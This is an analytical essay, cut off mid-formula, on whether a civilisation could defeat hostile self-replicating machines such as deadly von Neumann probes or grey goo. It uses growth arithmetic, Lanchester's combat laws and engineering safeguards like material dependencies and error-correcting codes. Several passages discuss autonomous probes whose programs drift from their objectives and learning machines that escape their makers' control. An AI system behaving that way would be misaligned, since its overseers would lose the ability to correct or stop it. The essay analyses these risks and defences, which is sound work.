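# Can a civilisation defeat hostile self-replicating machines by out-thinking them?

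## The claim, its assumptions and the arithmetic of replication

A replicator is anything that makes working copies of itself from what it finds around it. Bacteria and insects are replicators, and so are computer worms, which are programs that copy themselves across a network. For about a century, writers have imagined machines that gather raw material and build more machines like themselves. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) quotes a 1972 lecture by the physicist Freeman Dyson, who pictured a single "egg machine" whose offspring would grow into an industry able to build cities or launch spaceships. Dyson thought such machines could relieve mankind's economic troubles, but he added that using them unwisely would be "a rapid road to ecological disaster".

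A hostile replicator is one whose spread destroys or displaces those it meets, whether or not anyone designed it to. It differs from other dangers in that it multiplies. A machine that copies itself once a day, and whose copies do the same, has about a million descendants after twenty days and a billion after thirty. Any stock of weapons the defenders had on the first day is soon too small. Some writers conclude that a civilisation that detects hostile replicators cannot beat them by force and has to outthink them.

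Force here means destructive capacity that the defenders apply to replicators one by one or area by area, so the resources they need grow with the number of replicators. Shells are force, and so is an insecticide that crews spray field by field, even if a clever chemist made it. Intellectual superiority means an advantage in finding, choosing and applying countermeasures, and a countermeasure is any means of stopping replicators, from shooting them to preventing them from breeding. Because every weapon is a product of thought, one could credit any victory to intelligence afterwards. A practical test is how much more the defenders must use when the replicators double in number. They would need twice as many shells, but hardly any more resources to exploit a discovery, such as that the machines cannot copy themselves without a metal whose supply the defenders control.

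Two published statements come close to the claim without making it outright. Eric Drexler, the American engineer who popularised the idea of molecular machines, warned in *Engines of Creation* (1986) that AI systems could "out-think" whole societies. His warning is that a society can lose to a cleverer opponent whatever arms it holds. Inferring that a cleverer society can presumably beat a duller opponent is natural, but goes further. A machine that only copies itself cannot be deceived, divided or bargained with as a society can. In a passage of the same book reprinted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Drexler wrote that if nobody prepared, replicators "could easily be too tough, small, and rapidly spreading to stop". He meant microscopic machines that turn living matter into copies of themselves, the hypothetical mass that writers call grey goo.

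*How to Tell if Extraterrestrial Visitors Are Friend or Foe*, an opinion article in Scientific American by the astrophysicist Avi Loeb, comes closer to the claim. Loeb expects that any alien visitors would be machines, because living bodies are ill suited to journeys lasting many generations, and that a kind of natural selection would favour machines that last long, multiply quickly and spread fast. He imagines AI systems with 3-D printers that copy themselves on the surfaces of planets and adapt along the way. He advises watching what kind of data the probes seek, then seeing how they respond to human actions, and only then engaging their attention in a way that serves human interests. Humans might need an AI of their own to interpret the probes. Loeb writes that expertise and AI might be "more important than physical strength or natural intelligence" in deciding the outcome, but gives little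 argument for this. The article also ends by comparing the contest to a Wild West gunfight, where survival depends on speed and willingness to shoot because whoever draws first survives.

Freitas and Merkle are more hopeful about replicators in general. They point out that humanity has lived for thousands of years among replicators, from horses to viruses, and has managed the risks. The defences it developed against harmful organisms all have mechanical counterparts, which in their view should work at least as well, given "advance planning and strategic foresight". The record is real, but only a species that survived could have compiled it, and it covers organisms that nobody designed to defeat us. Freitas and Merkle also put much of the thinking before the outbreak, in rules and designs that keep replicators from working outside a controlled setting, whereas the claim concerns a civilisation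 that has already encountered hostile replicators.

### Six assumptions

Suppose that force does fail. It does not follow that thinking succeeds. For that, six things have to be true.

1. Detection comes in time. Every detector has a threshold, the smallest population of replicators that it can notice, and below that threshold the population grows unopposed. *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses*, an essay on microscopic machines, argues that a defence would have to deal with stealthy replication even at very low concentration, as well as with obvious destruction.

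2. The replicators do not think or adapt faster than the defenders. An adaptive opponent is a replicator that changes in response to countermeasures, through its own reasoning, its authors' work or natural selection. Natural selection requires no intelligence at all. Bacteria become resistant to drugs because there are very many of them and they breed fast, so a defender can be incomparably cleverer than its opponent and still fall behind.

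3. A weakness exists. Freitas and Merkle recommend that engineers build weaknesses in, for instance by making a replicator depend on an artificial "vitamin" absent from nature, or on a broadcast signal without which it cannot copy itself. A hostile designer would leave these out.

4. Thought can find the weakness. Some weaknesses show up only in experiments, and experiments take the time they take. A mind that runs a thousand times faster does not make a bacterial culture grow a thousand times faster.

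5. The defenders can deploy the remedy at scale before it is too late. The response time runs from detection until a countermeasure works at the scale needed, so manufacture, transport and permission count towards it along with the thinking.

6. The defenders act together. If one region leaves its replicators alone, they spread back into the regions that got rid of theirs. Loeb wants an international body such as the United Nations to set a single policy towards alien probes, with every government enforcing it, partly because mixed signals would make the probes' responses impossible to interpret.

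The six assumptions are demanding when taken together. If each had a 90% chance of holding, independently of the others, all six would hold about 53% of the time. At 80% each, that falls to about 26%. The assumptions are surely not independent, since early detection leaves more time for experiments and deployment, and a civilisation that coordinates well probably also detects well. The figures only show how quickly moderate doubts about each assumption lower the chance that all six hold.

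### Five kinds of intellectual superiority

"Superior intelligence" covers several advantages that do not always come together, and a defender may have one of them without the others.

- Depth is the ability to solve problems that others cannot solve however long they take. Example: a biologist devises a way of stopping an insect from breeding that no one had thought possible.
- Speed is the ability to reach an answer sooner. Example: a programmer repairs the flaw that a worm exploits within an hour, where a colleague would need a week.
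- Knowledge of the opponent is information about how the replicator works. Example: engineers know which "vitamin" a machine depends on, because they have its blueprint.
- Continued learning is the ability to change the countermeasure as the replicator changes. Example: a crew rewrites its jamming software each time the enemy's drones switch frequency.
- Coordination is the ability of many defenders to act on one plan. Example: neighbouring countries treat the same pest in the same season.

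A laboratory that does brilliant work slowly has depth without speed, and an agency that knows everything about a replicator but cannot persuade a neighbouring country to act has knowledge without coordination. Knowledge of the opponent may come from a lucky find or a spy rather than from cleverness, so a victory that rests on it is weaker evidence for the claim than one that rests on depth. Calling coordination "intellectual" is a stretch, since it depends as much on institutions as on minds, but it belongs here because efforts to choose and apply a countermeasure often fail without it.

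### How growth sets the timetable

While material lasts and nothing interferes, each replicator makes copies at a steady average rate, and the population follows the formula

N(t) = N₀ · exp(t/τ)

where N₀ is the number at the start and τ (the Greek letter tau) is the time in which the population multiplies by about 2.72. The doubling time is a little shorter, 0.69τ.

Suppose the population will end at some final size, and the defenders notice it when it has reached a fraction f of that size. The population still has to multiply by 1/f. Solving the formula for the time this takes gives

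time left = τ · ln(1/f)

Detection at a thousandth of the final population leaves 6.9τ, at a millionth 13.8τ, and at a trillionth 27.6τ. A detector a million times more sensitive therefore adds only 13.8τ, or about twenty doubling times, however good the old detector was. That is less than a day for a replicator that doubles every hour, but two decades for one that doubles every year, which would give a civilisation time to try many ideas and discard most of them.

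Slowing the replicators' growth is often more effective than detecting them earlier. Halving the growth rate doubles the remaining time. For defenders who detect the replicators at a millionth of their final population, that adds as much time as making the detector another million times more sensitive.

If a countermeasure removes each replicator with a constant probability per unit of time, r, the population changes at the rate (1/τ − r)·N. It shrinks only if r is greater than 1/τ, which means the average replicator has to last less than τ. If r is less than 1/τ, the population still grows, though more slowly, even if the defenders destroy enormous numbers of replicators.

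Force usually works differently, because a fixed stock of guns destroys a fixed number of replicators per day, c, whether a thousand are in the field or a billion. The population then changes at the rate N/τ − c, and it shrinks only while N is below c·τ. If a defence destroys 1,000 machines a day and τ is two days, this critical number is 2,000. A defence that opens fire when there are 1,900 machines destroys the last of them in six days, while one that opens fire when there are 2,100 faces about 4,000 after six days and 2.2 million after twenty.

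Delay pushes the defenders towards the wrong side of that number. If they wait for a time d, the population they face becomes exp(d/τ) times as large, so a delay of 2.3τ multiplies it by ten. A fixed force may be unable to deal with the larger population. Delay matters much less for a countermeasure with a constant removal rate r per replicator. If r is twice 1/τ, a population of N takes about τ·ln(N) to disappear, and a delay of d lengthens the clearance by only d. The damage the replicators do in the meantime still grows exponentially.

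### Lanchester's laws and the limits of better fighting

Cleverness might help by making the defenders better fighters. The standard way to weigh quality against numbers comes from the British engineer Frederick Lanchester, who contrasted two kinds of battle in *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916). In the ancient kind, with swords and shields, each man faces one opponent, and the larger army's surplus has to wait to fight. An army's strength is then the quality of its fighters times their number. Later writers call this the linear law.

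With guns, many can fire at one. The larger side delivers more fire, and it also spreads the fire it receives over more targets, so numbers count twice. Let D be the number of defenders and R the number of attackers. Each defender destroys p attackers per unit of time, and each attacker destroys q defenders:

dD/dt = −q·R and dR/dt = −p·D

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that p·D² − q·R² stays constant throughout the battle. Under the resulting square law, the side that starts with the larger value of quality times numbers squared has survivors at the end. In Lanchester's example, a machine gun does the work of sixteen rifles. Replacing a battalion of 1,000 riflemen takes 250 machine-gunners, rather than the 63 that would match its firepower, because each gunner then draws the fire of four riflemen and lasts a quarter as long. *Optimal allocation in combat models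 with multiple battlefields* (2026) states the same result as a threshold. The force needed to win rises in proportion to the enemy's number but falls only with the square root of one's own advantage in quality, so fighters a hundred times better can replace only ten times their number.

Suppose the attackers are replicators that start equal to the defenders in number and quality, then double ten times before the battle while the defenders' numbers stay the same. The defenders are then outnumbered 1,024 to one. To win, they need 1,024 times the attackers' quality under the linear law, and about 1.05 million times under the square law. Each further doubling of the attackers doubles the required quality under the linear law and quadruples it under the square law.

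Lanchester's laws do not fit past battles very well, according to MacKay (2005) in *Lanchester combat models*, partly because real battles tend to be a series of small engagements. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) likewise calls the results for particular historical engagements unsatisfactory. Writing in *Air Power Review*, Horwood, MacKay and Price examined data from several air campaigns and found that air combat does not obey the square law, although Lanchester expected aircraft to be one of its best examples because gunners aim at them individually. They also found that attack and defence follow different patterns.

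Other exponents are therefore worth trying. In D. S. Hartley's analysis of a range of battles, reported by MacKay, an army's strength rises roughly as the 0.7 power of its numbers, even less steeply than in the linear law, though the best fit varies enormously from battle to battle. Clark, Mudrik and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems*, simulated a swarm of drones defending a valuable target against another swarm. The number of defenders needed rose in direct proportion to the number of attackers, but fell only as the 0.6 power of the defenders' advantage in rate of fire. A defender with a fixed number of drones would therefore have to raise its rate of fire as the 1.67 power of the number of attackers.

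| How numbers count | Exponent | Quality needed after 10 doublings | After 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hartley's analysis, in MacKay | 0.7 | 128 times | 16,384 times |
| Linear law | 1 | 1,024 times | 1.05 million times |
| Simulated drone swarms, Clark and colleagues | 1.67 | about 104,000 times | about 11 billion times |
| Square law | 2 | 1.05 million times | 1.1 trillion times |

The row for the drone swarms applies the formula far beyond the range of the simulations, which used 50 to 100 attackers. The choice of law changes how many doublings the defenders can withstand, but under every law the quality they need grows exponentially with time. No army has kept improving its weapons a hundredfold every ten generations of its enemy for long.

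Tactics can do more than better weapons, so the case against fighting needs some qualification. In simulations by Clark and colleagues, two swarms of 40 drones had identical weapons, but the attackers destroyed every defender and the target because they steered around the defenders, who made no attempt to avoid them. Weapon range also mattered more than rate of fire. In the fitted formula, a defence with twice the attackers' range needs one-sixth as many defenders as one with equal range.

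MacKay gives a stronger example. An army with twice the numbers and a third of the quality wins a single battle under the square law. But if the smaller army can split the larger one in two and fight the halves in turn, it wins with nearly 60% of its force intact. In general, splitting an enemy into n equal parts divides its fighting strength by n. In the extreme case, by MacKay's formula, 1,000 defenders who could meet 1,024,000 replicators one at a time, all firing at each in turn, would need to be only about 2.4% better to win.

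The trouble is the time it takes. If each defender can destroy one replicator a day, the campaign lasts at least 1,024 days, and replicators that double even once every hundred days would double ten more times before it was over. Lanchester's equations leave this out because they contain no reinforcements. MacKay notes that a term for growth or reinforcement is easy to add. With growth on the replicators' side, the second equation becomes dR/dt = R/τ − p·D, and the defenders win only if at the start

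R/D < [√(1/τ² + 4pq) − 1/τ] / (2q)

With no growth this reduces to the square law. If a fighter on either side destroys one opponent in each period τ, the defenders need 1.62 times the replicators' number, whereas without growth equal numbers would give a draw. When growth is much faster than the killing on both sides, the condition becomes R < p·D·τ. This is the critical number c·τ again, where c is now p·D, the number of replicators the whole defence can destroy per unit of time. The replicators' quality q no longer appears in the condition, so it doesn't matter how well the defenders protect themselves. The replicators would outgrow the defence before their weapons could defeat it.

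So a civilisation has to use its intelligence to stop the growth, by cutting off something the replicators need for copying, making their offspring sterile, or finding a countermeasure that reaches every replicator at a rate above 1/τ. Better weapons delay the replicators by only a few doublings. *Exploring Fermi's Paradox using an Intragalactic Colonization Model* (2024) uses Lanchester's equations to settle disputes between civilisations over planets, giving each side a population and a "fighting effectiveness". In a model of that kind, intelligence can only improve fighting, which is where it helps least.

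The argument applies to a fixed stock of weapons. Force can keep pace only if it grows too. If a civilisation's weapons factories also built more factories, its arsenal could grow exponentially. If it multiplied as fast as the replicators, the ratio between them would stay constant and ordinary differences in quality would matter again. Success would depend partly on engineering and partly on the replicators' head start, since the defenders begin growing later. The factories would also be a second population of replicators, with its own risks.

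### Where the formulas stop applying

No population grows exponentially for ever. The usual correction multiplies the growth rate by (1 − N/K), where K is the largest population that the available material can support. *Modelling host population support for combat adversaries* (2022) combines this kind of growth with Lanchester's equations. The correction changes the timetable little, because growth slows noticeably only near the end. A population detected at a small fraction f of K still reaches half of K in almost exactly τ·ln(1/f).

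The ceiling changes the argument against force more. A population with a ceiling grows fastest at half of K, when it adds K/(4τ) members per unit of time. A defence that can destroy more than that wins however late it begins. The guns in the earlier example, which destroyed 1,000 machines a day when τ was two days, would beat any population with a ceiling below 8,000. Brute force may therefore be enough on a small island or in a closed network, provided the replicators do not destroy the defences first.

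Area weapons are a partial exception too. Lanchester showed that when troops fire into a region without aiming at individuals, the number they hit rises with the number of enemies there. A bomb that clears a hectare destroys all the replicators in it, whether there are ten or ten thousand. As long as the replicators stay in the same place, each strike removes a constant share of them, and frequent enough strikes can outpace their growth. Once they spread to new ground, the number of strikes needed rises again.

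Geometry also limits growth. Replicators that consume their surroundings soon exhaust the material in the middle, and then only those at the edge can multiply. If the edge of a flat patch advances at a steady speed, the population grows as the square of the time. A patch that has been spreading for one month needs another 31 months to become 1,024 times as large, and its edge is then only 32 times as long. Defenders who can stop the edge from advancing therefore have a far easier task than they would against exponential growth. They also have less need of very sensitive detectors, because a patch reaches 1% of its final area in a tenth of the time it takes to reach all of it.

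A patient opponent could remove this limit. *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses* describes microscopic machines that scatter throughout the Earth's living matter before they begin to multiply in earnest. Because these seeds are already everywhere, no front has to travel, and growth can be exponential in every place at once. The seeds also shorten the remaining time. If the ceiling is a million machines per seed, multiplication takes 13.8τ to reach it. Defenders have their best chance of finding the machines while they are still few, scattered and doing no visible harm.

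## Interstellar probes that destroy civilisations

A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft that flies to another star, mines the asteroids or moons there and builds copies of itself, which fly on to further stars. Many writers call it a von Neumann probe, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who studied self-copying machines in the 1940s. In the deadly probes scenario, somebody has released probes that destroy every civilisation they come across. Nobody has found one, so everything written about them is calculation or conjecture. The scenario is still worth studying as an extreme case, because the defenders know nothing about the machines and the makers may have had a head start of millions of years.

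### The dispute between Tipler and Sagan

The scenario grew out of an argument about whether aliens exist. In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler, extending earlier work by Michael Hart, reasoned that any civilisation somewhat ahead of ours could build a self-replicating probe, and that the descendants of a single probe would reach every star in the Galaxy. He estimated that this would take 300 million years, which is less than 5% of the Galaxy's age according to daviddarling.info. In The New York Review of Books, Tipler wrote that the astronomer Carl Sagan's calculations agreed with his own on the main point, that a civilisation that starts such a programme finishes it in less than a billion years. No probes have turned up in the solar system, and Tipler concluded that since aliens "are not here, they don't exist."

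Alex Ellery, a space engineer who is trying to develop self-replicating machines for the Moon, expects an even faster expansion. *Self-replicating probes are imminent* (Ellery, 2022) gives an example in which every probe builds two copies per generation and keeps working, so the population triples each time and passes 400 billion after 24 generations. Copying takes a few years at most, but a probe moving at a tenth of the speed of light needs a million years to cross the Galaxy, so flight time determines how long the expansion takes.

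Sagan and William Newman replied to Tipler in 1983. According to Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe* (2012), they assumed a much higher rate of replication than he had, so their probes would soon consume a huge share of the Galaxy's raw materials. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, puts the number at about 10⁴⁷ probes within 150 generations, which would then cannibalise one another. Sagan and Newman argued that prudent civilisations would foresee this and would prevent such machines or destroy them. Readers of *Physics Today* had raised similar worries in letters in 1982, including, according to Science Frontiers, that radiation in space might alter a probe's programs and change its objectives.

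Sagan and Newman's reply requires every civilisation to refrain from releasing probes. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes* points out that one civilisation's probes are enough to fill the Galaxy. The others' restraint makes no difference unless they can also destroy those probes, so the reply assumes that somebody can defeat a spreading population of replicators.

Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, disputes that runaway probes are a serious danger. Tipler had already suggested that engineers could design a probe so that faulty copies never function, and Wiley thinks a simple checksum might be enough. He also compares copying probes to cell division. Filling the Galaxy takes about 100 billion copies, roughly one per star, while a human body goes through about 100,000 times as many cell divisions in a lifetime, and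 many people never get cancer. By this comparison, even if engineers were no better than evolution at preventing harmful copying errors, the risk of a runaway probe somewhere in the Galaxy would be about a hundred-thousandth of one person's risk of cancer.

Comparing probes to cells in a body makes the probes seem easier to control than they would be. A body destroys most of its abnormal cells because they sit among healthy ones, but a probe that goes wrong may be light years from the nearest probe that could detect the fault.

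Wiley objects more fundamentally to what he calls biological bias, the assumption that machines must lack human powers of judgement. He argues that a probe from a very advanced civilisation would probably be more intelligent than any human and would recognise a harmful abnormality in its own offspring. If we cannot imagine a group of brilliant and wise human explorers turning into a cancer, he argues, we should not imagine it of probes either.

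This reassures a defender only about accidents. Wiley sets aside the case in which a malevolent civilisation releases a cancerous probe on purpose, because neither party to the dispute had it in mind. If he is right about machine intelligence, a probe designed to kill would be brilliant too, and a civilisation that hoped to out-think it would start at a disadvantage.

### Hunters that home in on radio signals

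Hostile probes entered the literature at about the same time. "The Great Silence", a 1983 paper by the scientist and novelist David Brin, included deadly probes among the possible explanations for why we have not detected other civilisations. In *Xenology*, Brin describes two ways such probes might arise. A civilisation might release them by accident, like the "berserkers" in Fred Saberhagen's novels. Or, in a variant by the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford, a paranoid species that wanted no competitors anywhere might fill the Galaxy with probes that listen for new radio traffic, home in on the source and bomb it.

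Hunters that copy themselves only as often as their patrol requires would answer Tipler's puzzle, because they would leave the Galaxy looking empty. One release would be enough to keep it that way. The obvious countermeasure for a young civilisation is to keep quiet, but it would have to know about the hunters before it invented radio. Brin notes that it is already too late for Earth to recall broadcasts such as *I Love Lucy*.

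Ellery derives a similar policy from game theory. He treats first contact as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. Players who meet only once and know nothing about each other should therefore attack. This result depends on those payoffs. A failed attack leaves the attacker with an enemy that now knows about it, so striking first makes sense only for a civilisation confident of destroying its target.

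Hunter probes can explain why we have detected no alien civilisations only if four conditions hold. At least one civilisation must have released them. The probes must have spread through the Galaxy and continued to follow their instructions for as long as new civilisations kept appearing. They must be able to catch a new civilisation before it spreads beyond their reach. They must also have left the Earth alone until now without humans noticing them.

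### How many hunters it takes to stop a newcomer

Sandberg and Armstrong (2013) applied game theory to the deadly probes scenario in *Hunters in the dark*. They predicted that if hunters could destroy civilisations elsewhere, even slowly replicating ones would very probably have found and destroyed humanity by now. This is a good reason to doubt that such hunters exist, but it does not show whether a civilisation could defeat them if they did.

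A newcomer under attack might survive by scattering, and a simplified calculation shows how much then depends on whether a hunter can strike more than once. Suppose the newcomer launches N probes of its own, one hunter can stop any number of them, and each fleeing probe comes within range of k hunters on average. If the encounters are independent, the chance of slipping past all of them is exp(−k), so the expected number of escapes is

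N · exp(−k)

To keep this below one, the hunters need k to exceed ln N, which is about 22 for four billion launches. Doubling the launches raises the required k by only 0.69. But if every interception destroys a hunter, for instance because it rams its target, the hunters need at least as many machines as the newcomer launches, and doubling the launches doubles that minimum. Whether mass launches work therefore depends on whether hunters survive their interceptions, which the newcomer probably doesn't know.

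If launching stations could copy themselves once a year, a single station would become more than four billion in 32 years, enough to make four billion launches with one launch each.

The hunters also have limited time, since they have to strike before the newcomer's probes are out of reach. Suppose they have 30 years from the newcomer's first radio signals. For each light year of distance, the signal takes one year to reach the hunter, and a hunter flying at a tenth of the speed of light takes ten years to make the trip back, for a total of 11 years. Only hunters within 2.7 light years would arrive in time, and no star other than the Sun is that close to Earth. Even hunters that fly at nearly the speed of light would have to start from within 15 light years, a region in which Wiley counts 52 stars. A few central bases would therefore be useless, and hunters would have to be kept waiting in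 almost every solar system for as long as their makers want the Galaxy to themselves.

This arithmetic covers only numbers, distances and speeds, so it does not show what superior intelligence would add. When the newcomer escapes, it does so by launching more probes than the hunters can catch, and it may still lose its home planet. This is the exception to the case against force, because the newcomer also replicates and so its arsenal grows exponentially too.

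Intelligence matters before the launches begin, because somebody has to suspect the danger and design factories that multiply quickly. After that, the outcome depends on industrial capacity. A civilisation that happened to have such factories and launched as many probes out of curiosity would escape just as well.

### Finding a dependency in someone else's machine

Defenders would gain more from cleverness if they could find something the hunters cannot do without. The most detailed list of such dependencies comes from engineers who worry about losing control of their own replicators. *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?* (Ellery and Eiben, 2019) proposes several layers of safeguards for self-copying machines on the Moon. One such machine, building two copies per generation, would have about two million descendants after 13 generations.

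Two of the layers work by withholding materials the machines need. The Moon has very little sodium or chlorine, so the machines would depend on common salt from Earth. Without it they could not make silicone plastics, a type of magnet that their motors need, or the molten electrolyte in which they refine metals. Tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium would come from a central supply near the lunar south pole. Withholding these would stop the machines making tool steel, other magnets and cathodes for the vacuum tubes they use instead of microchips.

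Further safeguards stop the machines from changing. Each machine carries several copies of its instructions, protected by error-correcting codes, which add redundant digits so that mistakes can be detected and repaired. A linear increase in the resources used for these codes reduces the error rate exponentially. The neural networks that control the machines have fixed weights, so they cannot learn. Ellery and Eiben admit that this is a practical drawback, because no two printed circuits come out quite alike and some adjustment of the weights would be useful for fine-tuning. *The prospect of von Neumann probes* (2022) describes another safeguard, a counter that destroys a machine's memory after a set number of generations. It is modelled on the caps of chromosomes, which shorten as cells divide.

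Defenders who did not design the machine could find some of these dependencies. If they captured a hunter or its wreckage, they could work out which elements it contains and compare them with what is available nearby. Cobalt would stand out because it is scarce; by the abundances Ellery lists, the solar system has about 1,700 atoms of iron for each atom of cobalt. The defenders could learn that the machine needs cobalt magnets without understanding how its makers think.

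Using the discovery is much harder. Withholding salt can stop replication on the Moon because the Moon lacks it. Ellery and Eiben say that this would fail on Mars, and Ellery expects interstellar probes to obtain salts from carbon-rich asteroids, of which the asteroid belt contains thousands. A probe that must reproduce at any star it reaches has to use materials that are common everywhere, so its designer will already have removed the dependencies most useful to a defender. Guarding every useful asteroid would mean relying on force rather than out-thinking the probes.

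The safeguards against change help the defenders more. A hunter that cannot learn or evolve will repeat a mistake for ever, and so will all its copies. Defenders who survive the first attacks could study the pattern, try different tricks, and keep using one that works. Ellery points out that the makers could broadcast new designs to their probes, but if they live 1,000 light years away, news of the trick would take 1,000 years to reach them and the correction another 1,000 years to return. Defenders could also attack the broadcast channel, because a forged message could disable the hunters. If a good cipher protects the channel, though, intelligence may not be enough to break in.

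The probes may have a second weakness. Their makers have to live in the same Galaxy, so even a malevolent designer has a reason to give the probes some way to recognise friends, such as a password, a signal or a list of stars to avoid. A defender who learned the method might pass as a friend.

All of this assumes that the hunters are rigid. Ellery also says that an interstellar probe needs a high degree of autonomy because it will meet unforeseen conditions, and that adapting to them implies some capacity to learn or evolve. Ellery and Eiben doubt that anyone can allow learning or evolution and still keep it within bounds, writing that "partial control is no control". The makers must therefore choose between rigid hunters, which are easier to trick, and hunters that learn, which are more dangerous to everyone, including their makers. Humanity could not know in advance which kind it faced.

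### Predators among the probes

Hostile probes might end the threat themselves by preying on each other. Wiley discusses a 2005 proposal by the astrobiologists Chyba and Hand that mutant probes might abandon exploration and consume other probes as ready-made raw material. A food web of probes might develop in one corner of the Galaxy and never leave it.

Wiley objects that predators have to catch their prey. Predators on Earth can do this because prey animals stop to eat and sleep, and do not spend their lives running away from a common centre. Probes travel outwards at top speed and pause only to copy themselves, which predators must also do. A predator that arises by mutation east of the starting point can never catch the probes heading west. It may keep probes out of a region behind it, which Wiley calls a predator shadow, and enough predators on all sides could confine the whole expansion.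 He thinks so many mutations are unlikely, and that probes from several civilisations would together fill the gaps.

In 2019 Duncan Forgan modelled such an ecology with the Lotka-Volterra equations, which biologists use for predators and prey. In their simplest form, with H ordinary probes and P predators, they are

dH/dt = H/τ − a·H·P and dP/dt = b·H·P − P/σ

Here τ is the replication time of the ordinary probes, which are the prey, σ is how long predators last without prey, and a and b measure how often predators make a kill and how much they gain from it. Predators multiply when prey is plentiful and decline when it runs short, and then the prey recovers. For small swings, the cycle takes 2π√(τσ), or about 6,300 years if τ and σ are both 1,000 years. In Forgan's version, which also lets the probes spread through space, an equilibrium with a large population of prey replaces the oscillations.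 Ellery concludes that predators would not explain the absence of probes.

The equations also apply if the defenders deliberately release predators of their own to attack the hostile probes. This might let them rely on design more than firepower, because the predators multiply as their prey do and nobody has to build each one. But in this model the predators only hold the hostile probes at a constant average number and never eliminate them. At the point of balance, each hostile probe faces a removal rate of a·P, which equals its replication rate of 1/τ, so the population neither grows nor shrinks. Real populations consist of whole machines, so a deep trough could wipe out the hostile probes around one star, though others would survive elsewhere and return. The defenders would also have to trust the predators to leave their own machines alone.

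Ellery's main answer to Forgan is that predators would hardly have time to evolve, because filling the Galaxy takes only 24 generations. That number is doubtful, because 24 generations could span the Galaxy's 100,000 light years only if the average flight were about 4,000 light years long. If probes hop between neighbouring stars, about five light years apart, a line of descent that crosses the Galaxy takes about 20,000 generations. Hunters on permanent patrol also wear out and need replacing. If each lasts a million years, a billion years of patrol adds another thousand generations.

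So the argument has to rest on Ellery's other answer, which is that error-correcting codes can make copying almost as accurate as the designer wants. The codes could also prevent the problem Axel Kowald suggested in 2015, that copying errors would pile up until the probes stopped working. Hunters might well decay or devour one another if their designer were careless about copying errors, but a defender has no way to cause that carelessness.

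### A metallurgist's doubts

Everything so far depends on a probe being able to make a copy of itself from rock. In *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*, Marinko (2026) raises four doubts about this step and argues that it may be the hardest of all, though most accounts cover it in a sentence.

- Concentrating ore. On Earth this relies on gravity, water and air, which asteroids largely lack. Magnetic and electrostatic methods exist, but nobody has demonstrated them in microgravity at industrial scale, and they work poorly on fine, clinging dust.
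- Furnaces. Smelting needs heat-resistant linings, and making a lining needs a furnace.
- Closure, the share of its own parts that a system can make. A NASA study of 1980 assumed 90 to 96%, with the rest coming from home. The missing parts are the most difficult ones, such as semiconductors, precision bearings, sensors and the insulation on wires.
- Ageing. Marinko assumes voyages of tens of thousands of years, whereas experience with machines in space goes back about fifty.

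Readers of the essay replied that some asteroids contain metallic iron and nickel, that others are rich in organic compounds, and that living things have copied themselves from raw materials for billions of years. Ellery's designs partly answer the objection about closure, since they use vacuum tubes, which need no semiconductor factory, and he has already printed electric motors. Ageing is less of a problem for probes that fly to a neighbouring star at a tenth of the speed of light, which takes about 50 years. It remains a serious problem if 24 generations are to cover the Galaxy, because the average flight would last some 40,000 years.

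Marinko has the stronger argument on closure for now. He asks for a complete process that turns raw rock into finished parts without supplies from Earth. Ellery and Eiben's scheme covers much of this process, with reactions for materials from iron to silicone, but it still needs salt from Earth. They treat that need as a safety feature, but it also means the machine isn't fully self-sufficient.

Life shows that self-copying systems are possible, and a civilisation millions of years older than ours may have solved all four problems. If it only barely solved them, its probes would have bottlenecks that a defender could look for, such as furnace linings that need a rare mineral or chips that only one kind of factory can make. Such weaknesses would be much harder to find if it had solved the problems as completely as bacteria have.

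## Grey goo and the nanotechnology shields proposed against it

Bacteria already do what Marinko doubts a probe could do, and in *Engines of Creation* Drexler imagined engineers building something similar but tougher. He expected microscopic machines called assemblers to build products molecule by molecule, including more assemblers. Robert Freitas's *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (2000) quotes a passage in which Drexler describes artificial "plants", with leaves no more efficient than the solar cells of the 1980s, crowding out real plants and filling the biosphere with inedible foliage. Artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and turn the living world to dust within days. Drexler thought a simple laboratory accident could start this. The machines need not be grey or gooey, and the name "grey goo" was a reminder that something able to wipe out life might be less inspiring than a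 species of crabgrass.

### Designing the defence before the threat exists

Drexler proposed an active shield, a defensive system that would search for dangerous replicators and disable them automatically, much as white blood cells deal with bacteria. *The Superswarm Option* (Marlow, 2004) reprints his description. Replicators would build the shield's hardware, so there would be plenty of it. AI would do the engineering, which Drexler expected to give the shield "the equivalent of a million-year lead in technology". The figure makes sense if automated designers work a million times faster than people and so do a million years' work in one. In the laboratory, the builders would repeatedly invent attackers and then defences against them, until they knew the minimum defence that reliably wins.

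This is out-thinking an opponent in the fullest sense, but nearly all the thinking happens before the opponent exists. Engineers can start that early because they can simulate molecular machines long before anyone can make them. The Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats* also relies on this point. The institute, which Drexler founded, calls the practice "designing ahead".

The million-year lead depends on who has the software. At that speed, whichever side starts a week earlier is 19,000 years of design work ahead. Simulation also finds only the weaknesses that the simulated physics contains. A defence must also be built before it can stop anything, and Marlow points out that this requires working nanotechnology, so the threat may arrive first. He expects the earliest stage of the technology to be the most dangerous.

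### Waste heat

Freitas made the first systematic attempt to quantify the scenario. He estimates that the smallest machine able to digest living matter would have about 70 million atoms, weigh roughly as much as the smallest cells, and have a replication time τ of about 100 seconds. Life on Earth weighs about 5 × 10¹⁵ kg, of which 23% is carbon, and that carbon limits how many diamond-like machines could be built. By the exponential formula, the descendants of one machine would reach that limit in 76τ, or about two hours.

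Distance is one limit on how fast the machines can spread. Machines that drift on the wind at 10 metres per second need 23 days to reach the far side of the Earth. An attacker can shorten this by releasing them at many sites. The time falls with the square root of the number of sites, so about 500 sites would reduce it to a day.

Heat is harder to avoid. Building a kilogram of machine would probably release about 100 megajoules (MJ), five times as much as burning a kilogram of wood. The Earth can get rid of extra heat only by becoming warmer and radiating more. If the last doubling of the population releases an amount of heat E, the shortest time it can take without pushing the surface above a temperature T is

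E / (4πR²εσT⁴ − S)

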